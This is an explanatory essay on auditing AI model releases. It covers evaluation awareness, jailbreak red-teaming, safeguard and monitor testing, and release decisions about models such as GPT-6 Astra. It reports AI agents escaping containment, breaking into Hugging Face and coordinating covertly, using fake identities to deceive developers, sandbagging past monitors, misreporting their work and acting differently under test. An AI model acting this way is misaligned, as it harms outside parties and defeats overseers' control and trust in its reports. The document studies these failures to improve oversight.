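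A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on it by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review the records of automated behaviour audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The sandbox rate of 3.1% may therefore be wrong, and readers can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

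In a study published in November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. These results are the opposite of what most people would probably guess, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

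The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the result. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it respected them only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The study shows that auditors cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed safety margin in one direction. It does not show that tests generally make models look worse than they are, because it covered only six models and its test cases only roughly matched the real ones. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a recognised test can still help to compare models.

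A case from AISI's testing shows why a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse bad behaviour. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

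Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A model that wrongly decides it is in a test could attack a customer in the same way.

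XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains this. An auditor can make a recommendation without settling this dispute. Misbehaviour in a test should count nearly in full whether or not the model recognised the test, but good behaviour should count for less if it did. Before relying on such behaviour, the auditor should ask for evidence from real work, such as monitored use by the company's own staff.

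In the invented example, the auditors can search the records of the 600 clean runs for signs that the agent suspected a test, and calculate a separate upper bound on the failure rate from the runs without such signs. If the agent suspected a test as often as Mythos 5.2 did for AISI, only 24 runs would remain, and 24 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 12%. More runs of the same tasks would help little, so the auditors would do better to make the tasks more realistic, for instance by building them from records of the company's own work. Even then, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

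## Judging evidence that safeguards and security hold

Ordinary customers don't try to make an agent fail, so a random sample of their tasks gives a fair estimate of how often it fails. Attackers, however, drop attempts that fail, improve those that nearly work, and can share a successful method with thousands of people. An auditor could send 10,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, see the model refuse every one, and still miss a bypass that many people are using a week after launch.

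*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much random testing can miss. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weakest of the four. With an expert steering the search, the totals rose to 385 and 231.

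### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK government says AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Auditors therefore learn more by measuring how much work a bypass takes than by asking whether one exists. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI reports a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart.

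FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. An attacker using its toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000. It warns that this result does not certify either model as secure, because it tested only a selection of known attacks and a skilled attacker could do better.

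Hours of red-teaming also aren't directly comparable across tests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, but much less time for other kinds of harm. Testers' access also differs. OpenAI's internal red team could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outside attackers cannot see. The number of hours is therefore hard to use unless a report also describes the testers' skill and access and the subjects they covered.

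A safeguard that takes a lot of effort to break may still protect little if attackers have to break it only once. AISI's experts spent six hours on their jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If 1,000 people used such a method, the work would come to about 22 seconds per person. The harm then depends on how quickly the company notices and blocks the method.

These tests of 2026 differ in what they can support:

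| Target | Testers and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, hacking | AISI, six hours of expert work | A jailbreak that worked on every request supplied; AISI could not check the final safeguards |
| Four models, several subjects | FAR.AI, several hundred thousand automated prompts | Universal jailbreaks for two models, none for the other two |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking and biology | OpenAI, with about 200,000 GPU-hours in one measured part of its automated search | New jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits; OpenAI added protections |
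| GPT-6 Astra | Four private red-team organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The last two results are consistent, given the criteria for a successful jailbreak. OpenAI asked the private organisations for jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited help while leaving the model able to do the work. A jailbreak that produced one forbidden answer, or left the model too confused to finish an attack, might not have counted. OpenAI's own search also used more information about the safeguards. The private organisations' result is good evidence against an easy, powerful bypass, but it doesn't show that Astra had none.

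A long search that finds vulnerabilities can be more reassuring than a short one that finds none, provided the developer fixes what the testers find. AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The companies could then fix vulnerabilities that attackers might otherwise have found first.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders who find ways to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI ran one for biology with GPT-5.5. These programmes bring in people with methods that a small red team would not think of, and they can continue after launch. A valid claim proves that a bypass exists, but an unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that none does, because the company may not know how many people tried or for how long. Someone who finds a bypass may also prefer to keep it or sell it. A bounty is a useful addition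 to a red team, but auditors shouldn't treat the weeks it runs as hours of testing.

### Testing with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need to test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm the model could help cause if the safeguards failed or a thief removed them. Tests with safeguards show how hard it is for a user to get that help. How often a model refuses requests doesn't show how dangerous it would be if stolen, because that depends on what the model knows.

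In an example using older models, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

Developers now run several safeguards together, so auditors also need to know which ones were on during a test. OpenAI measured Astra's jailbreak scores without its production filters. In production, software examines conversations and sends suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer. OpenAI reported that experts who kept attacking GPT-5.5 got it to fail on biological requests, but that the filter identified the most serious jailbreaks.

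Adding a filter to a model's own refusals helps much less if the same attack defeats both. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in ten. Then 0.85% of the requests would get past both layers if their failures were unrelated, but 8.5% would if every prompt that got past the model also got past the filter. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. Auditors have to attack the complete system to learn whether this worked, because multiplying the two layers' published failure rates assumes that the failures are unrelated.

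The source of the test prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. On one set of high-risk biological jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. But the attacking software had built those prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol's low score was expected. Astra's high score is more convincing because OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. A harder test resembled a real attack more closely, because the attacker could adapt to Astra's answers and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time.

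A safeguard can also fail by blocking legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Auditors should report both figures, because a developer can raise the first by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Customers who get too many refusals will press the company to loosen the filter after launch.

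### Monitoring and identity checks

Monitoring lets a company stop an attack that other safeguards have missed. Auditors can measure its detection rate by planting known attacks in ordinary traffic, without telling the people who respond to alerts. They should also count false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million daily tasks are attacks, and the monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. Staff would receive about 1,100 alerts a day, of which 95 are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 23 people a full working day. Five reviewers could not keep up, so the 95% detection rate would be a poor guide to how many attacks the company stops.

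The planted cases also have to include a model that is trying to hide its actions. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Monitors could catch most careless misbehaviour and still have this weakness.

OpenAI's monitor for customers checks for actions that the user did not authorise, and it can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the agent is acting, so harm may already have happened when it intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests together or pause the conversation, so a test in ChatGPT would overstate the protection that some business customers receive.

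A reported response time should state what it is measured from. In AISI's July test of Mythos 5 and other models, staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on the 28th, but the unauthorised behaviour had occurred between the 25th and the 28th. The time from the first harmful action to the shutdown matters more to a victim than the time from the alert. An auditor can measure the longer interval with an unannounced drill, preferably at night or on a weekend.

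Identity checks let a developer offer risky functions to defenders while withholding them from other users. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks on building working exploits with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. The gap suggests that the ordinary restrictions have a large effect, but it also shows how much an impostor or a thief with a stolen account would gain.

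OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and it keeps monitoring them. The model still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests. Refusal rates don't measure how many impostors the company admits, so auditors would have to test the identity check by submitting false applications and trying to take over test accounts.

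### Protecting the weights and containing the model

None of these safeguards protects a stolen copy of the weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, limits who can reach them, restricts the data that can leave its network and watches for attempts to copy them. These measures are sensible, but listing them shows only that the company has them. To test whether they work, auditors can hire specialists to act as a dishonest employee or an intruder with a staff password, and ask them to try to move a dummy file the same size as the weights out of the network. The result applies to attackers of about the same skill. It would be weak evidence about the best-funded state attackers, against whom RAND considered full protection impossible.

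Containment has to stop the model itself from getting out. This matters most when auditors turn off safeguards to measure what the model can do, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### How an audit caused harm at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of the hacking ability of several models, including an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran the models as agents in isolated environments, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in this service and used it first to exchange messages, then to reach the internet.

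Some of them began looking for answers to their test on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained passwords and some private data. They were trying to complete hacking exercises, which they had found a way to work on together, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. That was twelve days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

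OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it removed protections and gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. These choices made the test both useful and dangerous. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the others' message exchange. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made this worse. They were 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI thinks some of the 198 may have been impossible.

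OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring of written reasoning had covered these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but investigators had improved the monitoring using what they knew about the incident, and an attack is easier to detect after studying it. A second experiment compared the research setup with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, which could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Good behaviour in the finished product therefore gave little assurance about how the same model would behave during testing.

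AISI's incident later that month shows that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected an agent's malicious code.

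OpenAI responded by changing the test environment and the monitoring. It now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions. It is isolating, limiting or replacing the shared services that those machines can reach, and developing tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once. Its new monitoring rule covers evaluations with tools as well as reinforcement learning. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools.

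The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a trained model) that it covers, but OpenAI says the increase varies widely between kinds of work. The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports an outside estimate that investigating the incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, since it was also preparing for Astra.

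The September escape, in which another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot, was an early test of these changes. Containment failed again, and although monitoring raised the alarm within minutes this time rather than days, the run continued for more than two hours. That is far longer than the 30 minutes staff have to dismiss a top-priority alert. OpenAI's detection seems to have improved more than its ability to respond.

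Auditors who plan to turn off safeguards should therefore check the containment first. They should give the model internet access only if the test needs it, confirm that each exercise has a permitted solution, and have someone who can stop the run watch it. In the invented example, the auditors give the agent copies of business tools with fake customers and payment accounts, so an unauthorised payment moves no real money.

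### Rating and fixing what testers find

Testers may report dozens of weaknesses, and engineers need to know which ones can delay a launch. A rating should combine the possible harm, how easily an attacker could repeat the method, and whether another safeguard would stop it. OpenAI rates a jailbreak by measuring how much more prohibited help it produces, then how much it weakens the model, because some jailbreaks get past the refusals but leave the model less able to do the task. For hacking, OpenAI first tests jailbreaks on a small group of exercises, then runs the full set on the jailbreaks that look serious.

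Developers do not yet share one scale, so a "high" finding at one company may be "medium" at another. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Until one exists, a published rating needs its definition beside it. The company in the invented example uses these:

| Rating | Meaning | Before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm to outsiders is possible, and no existing safeguard reliably prevents it | Engineers fix it and an auditor confirms the fix |
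| High | Serious harm is possible, but another tested safeguard usually prevents it | Engineers fix it, or the chief technology officer accepts the risk in writing |
| Medium | Harm would be limited, or the attack needs unusual access | Engineers set a date for the fix |
| Low | Little harm is likely | Auditors record it |

Whether the auditors rate a finding critical or high depends on evidence about the other safeguard. If nobody has tested the monitor that is supposed to catch an attack, the auditors should rate the finding as if the monitor did not exist.

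Once the engineers deliver a fix, the testers repeat the original attack on the version that will launch. Then they try variations, because a filter may have learned to recognise only the exact wording in the report. They also send ordinary requests to check that the fix does not block legitimate work. Finally, they search for new bypasses, preferably with at least one tester who did not find the first. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks and runs them again on later models. When it tested Astra this way, none of the earlier cyber jailbreaks produced a successful exploit that met OpenAI's criteria. These regression tests take little effort and show whether an old weakness has returned, but they can't reveal a new one.

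Closing one route may not keep agents contained, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. After agents compromised the shared package service, the company removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. The fix had left them able to reach a service with other weaknesses, so the later decision to isolate or replace such services deals with the cause more directly.

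### The bypass at hour 31

The red team in the invented example has 25 person-days and spends much of that time learning the product, preparing prohibited requests and writing reports. Only time spent attacking the launch version counts towards the 40 tester-hours in the cyber bar. At hour 31, one tester finds a method that gets past both the refusals and the filter on most of the prohibited hacking requests. A second tester reproduces it from the notes, so it counts as repeatable. The only remaining safeguard is the review of suspicious accounts, which can catch misuse only after it has happened. The auditors rate the finding critical.

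The engineers install a patch at the end of day 8. The red team has one person-day left, and setting up the new version takes two hours, which leaves six for retesting. The original method no longer works, and neither do the variations the testers try. They find no other bypass.

The product manager says that the testers have now spent 37 hours and found a single problem, which the engineers have fixed. The bar requires 40 hours without a repeatable bypass, and the testers found one at the end of the first 31 hours. Only the six hours they have spent attacking the patched version count toward the 40. The earlier hours still provide some information, because a patch that only adds a block should not reopen routes that were already closed.

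Testers would probably find nothing in six hours even if the patch had only blocked the reported method. Suppose skilled testers find a new bypass once every 31 hours on average, at random times. They would have an 82% chance of finding nothing in six hours and a 28% chance of finding nothing in 40, so even the full 40-hour requirement is a modest test. Lowering the chance to 5% would take about 93 hours of testing. One discovery gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, and testers who already know the system may find the next bypass sooner.

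Three testers would need about a day and a half to complete the missing 34 hours. The plan allows the auditors to take some time from the infrastructure review, but they have already cut that review by a quarter, and the extra testing would take more than four person-days from it. The lead auditor refuses because the review covers the monitoring and account controls that would have to catch the next bypass. The cyber result is therefore inconclusive, which counts as a miss.

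The critical finding is a separate matter, and the team can close it because an auditor has confirmed that the reported method and its tested variations fail on the launch version. "Fixed" in the record can mean no more than that. The auditors write: "We could not reproduce the reported bypass after the patch. Six hours of retesting found no other. The 40-hour bar has not been met."

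## Choosing between release, limited release and delay

The auditors in the invented example needed about 3,000 clean runs and 40 hours of clean red-teaming, but they have only 600 runs and six hours. Under the company's rules, the chief technology officer cannot release the model as planned unless somebody asks for a risk acceptance. The officer can still release the model to fewer users, disable part of it, delay the release, or cancel it. Which of these options helps depends on what the auditors are worried about.

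### Options between full release and refusal

If the main concern is misuse, the company can limit the release to vetted users. For example, a bank's security team can use a model whose hacking filter may be unreliable while the red team keeps testing the filter. Vetting helps much less when the model itself takes actions that the user didn't authorize, because an honest customer's agent can delete the wrong files as easily as anyone else's.

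A trial on a small share of ordinary traffic is more useful for accidental failures. Suppose the agent causes serious harm in one task out of 10,000, and the company gives it 1% of the million daily tasks while the old model handles the rest. The agent will cause serious harm about once a day, so there is a 95% chance of at least one case within three days. Over those three days, the trial would produce about three cases on average, compared with about 300 in a full release. But the company learns nothing unless its monitors or customers notice the failures. A trial also gives little protection against attackers, who can keep opening accounts until one is assigned to the new model.

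The company can also remove the function that makes a harm possible. If engineers disconnect an agent from payment systems, it cannot make unauthorised payments, whatever instructions it receives. A filter that blocks hacking requests is weaker, because the model still has the ability to hack and the filter may miss a request. Auditors should say whether a proposed limit removes a function or only filters requests.

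A delay is worthwhile when somebody will use the time for a test or repair that could change the decision. In the example, the auditors know exactly which runs and hours of attack are missing. If nobody can name the missing work, a delay postpones the decision without reducing the uncertainty. Refusing release makes sense when the fault is in the weights and engineers cannot correct it without further training. That training would produce a different model, which would need another audit.

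As long as the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can reverse any of these choices. In June 2026, for instance, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Anthropic restored them 19 days later. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as building a working exploit or leaking data.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the options, because even one person in a vetted group can share the file with everybody. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time, this time indefinitely, to run more safety checks. Sam Altman explained that the company could not take the model back after releasing it. OpenAI published the weights the following month.

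### How OpenAI delayed and then released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It had also set monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and tests. It would also advise outside testers on security so that they could run the riskier evaluations safely.

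Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described OpenAI's delay of Astra as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the plan. The launch date had not been public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI slowed development as well as release. It had already paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, when the company announced that Astra was at the Critical level.

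The evidence for that level was mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest practical challenges set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI was right to give the adapted attack's success more weight than Irregular's negative result.

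To release Astra, OpenAI needed evidence about whether the model could cause severe harm, either in the hands of attackers or by attacking somebody on its own. Against attackers, it relied on refusals, filters and red-teaming, and withheld the most advanced hacking functions from ordinary users. Accounts that looked risky got a model that refused more requests. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. Starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later is sensible, because a company cannot take back an exploit once someone has it.

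For the model's own conduct, OpenAI published several comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking users first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
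| Followed improper instructions found on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built these situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict what customers will see. In a more ordinary test, it replayed over 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Before selling Astra, the company used it internally, first under restrictions and then more widely. It based the monitoring for customers on the system it had built for its own staff.

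An internal report on all these safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made its recommendation, and then to OpenAI's leadership, which judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI began a staged launch on 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got the model that day and other paying customers would follow. People on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get it.

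A company can also limit a release by offering a weaker model. Many customers need help with spreadsheets and ordinary programming, and the company can serve them without giving them its most dangerous model. On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it placed below the Critical level. On a test of turning recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

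### Was the evidence for Astra strong enough?

In the most troubling outside result, AISI found that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it carried on after the testers had told it that any target not on a permitted list was off limits.

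AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced its behavior. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify releasing Astra on the grounds that it will restrain itself, so the case for release depends heavily on the monitors that can interrupt it.

Those monitors were known to miss some sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. When testers told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

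This matters more for the thresholds that OpenAI concluded Astra had not reached, Critical in biology and High in AI research, because those conclusions rely on low scores. It does not undermine the Critical rating in cybersecurity, which rests on things Astra visibly did. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra sandbagged without being instructed to, but Astra's low scores deserved less confidence than an earlier model's would have.

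Sandbagging remained hard to catch even when a monitor was also given the model's actions. On the same test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring had the full record but caught almost none of the cases for either model. Such monitors did much better when the actions themselves showed wrongdoing, and caught every case in a test where Astra attacked a planted target on instructions. AISI found that Astra had gained abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test it working as an agent.

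The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued that several of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment and what the model cannot do lacked justification. Decision-makers and customers needed to know at launch that a test without failures does not show that the model will behave reliably in other settings, but OpenAI did not add this warning until it revised the alignment section six days later.

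OpenAI's evidence was strongest on misuse. Four outside teams had looked for a powerful jailbreak, and ordinary users could not get the advanced functions anyway. A narrower release would have been easier to defend, given the weaker evidence on the model's own conduct. For example, OpenAI could have kept Astra off the API connections where its monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the agent, at least until OpenAI had explained AISI's result.

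### Why OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after launching GPT-6, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain on the model's shortcomings in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

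The same model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult, as OpenAI wanted. Jain described this improvement and the regression as a trade-off. An agent that stops at every obstacle is useless, but one trained to push through them may treat a permission check as another obstacle. If that caused the regression, a new filter would not have fixed it. OpenAI planned to find the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

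A limited release would have been a poor fit for GPT-6.1. Vetting customers guards against deliberate misuse, but these failings would have hurt people using the model in good faith. A trial on a small share of traffic relies partly on customers noticing problems, but customers often learn what an agent has done from the agent's own report, and GPT-6.1's reports were unreliable.

Refusing the release also deprived paying customers of fairly little, because they could already use GPT-6 Astra. They missed only the newer version's improvements, whereas refusing GPT-6 itself would have left them with a much older model. OpenAI did release another model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a comparison.

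A model withheld from the public can still pose a risk inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that most recent rogue-agent incidents had come from internal evaluations, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1. The company had already stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models because of the escape on 20 September. Mint reported that the escape involved a different model.

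The LessWrong post was more pessimistic. Its author believed that OpenAI could produce GPT-6.1 largely within a week of training, and argued that pauses in training achieve little if a developer can catch up so quickly. This is a fair criticism of pauses meant to slow the whole field. It is a weaker argument against refusing to release a faulty model, because the refusal protects customers from that model however soon the next one arrives.

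### What had changed by GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the refusal. OpenAI had aimed to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update than the company had planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, and it reserved the version that refuses fewer hacking requests for a smaller group approved under the Daybreak Red programme.

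| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Staged release, 3 September | Refused, 28 September | Released, 17 November |
| Staying within its limits | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Below OpenAI's bar | Similar to GPT-6 on most alignment tests |
| Reporting its work | Misrepresented coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol | Below OpenAI's bar | More likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles |

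The bottom row is awkward for OpenAI, which decided not to release GPT-6.1 partly because of its poor reporting, then released GPT-6.2, which reports its work less fully than GPT-6 does. The decisions could still be consistent. Leaving out an obstacle is often less serious than claiming to have done something that never happened, and GPT-6.2 may report much better than GPT-6.1 did. Jain's statement on GPT-6.1 included no failure rates, so readers can't use it to check whether that is true. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing results from the same reporting test for all three models, along with the score GPT-6.1 would have needed for release.

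Without those numbers, outsiders have reason to wonder about commercial pressure. Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Safety did not improve on every measure. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which both new models refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model was the first OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI research.

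The blogger thezvi credited OpenAI for reporting all this plainly, but argued that flat alignment scores mean the company is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress while an outside group found large gains, and thezvi suspected that the model had recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. That remains a guess, since different tests often disagree for more ordinary reasons. The broader criticism is sounder, because a steady alignment score is weaker evidence when the model is better at recognising the test.

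### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it faced an early case of being unable to rule out a dangerous ability. Its policy at the time required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The protections included filters aimed at a narrow range of weapons questions and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, the same day without these protections.

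Anthropic's reasoning resembles OpenAI's about Astra fifteen months later. Overprotecting a harmless model wastes some computing power and wrongly blocks some questions, which is less serious than the risk that a poorly protected dangerous model helps someone build a weapon. Anthropic had its safeguards ready at launch, so its caution did not require a delay. OpenAI, however, had to spend several weeks strengthening and testing Astra's safeguards after the worrying results came in.

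Critics questioned how strict the precaution was. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights is extremely hard, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic had lowered the standard to match the security it already had.

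Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic reported in the system card that the final model did this much less, and released it. The version Apollo advised against never went on sale, which is a good outcome provided somebody repeats Apollo's tests on the final model.

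### Mythos, Fable and the release pause

Anthropic limited the risk from Claude Mythos by offering it only to approved organisations, then released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Anthropic made the arrangement permanent with later pairs of Fable and Mythos models, where both models in a pair share one set of weights.

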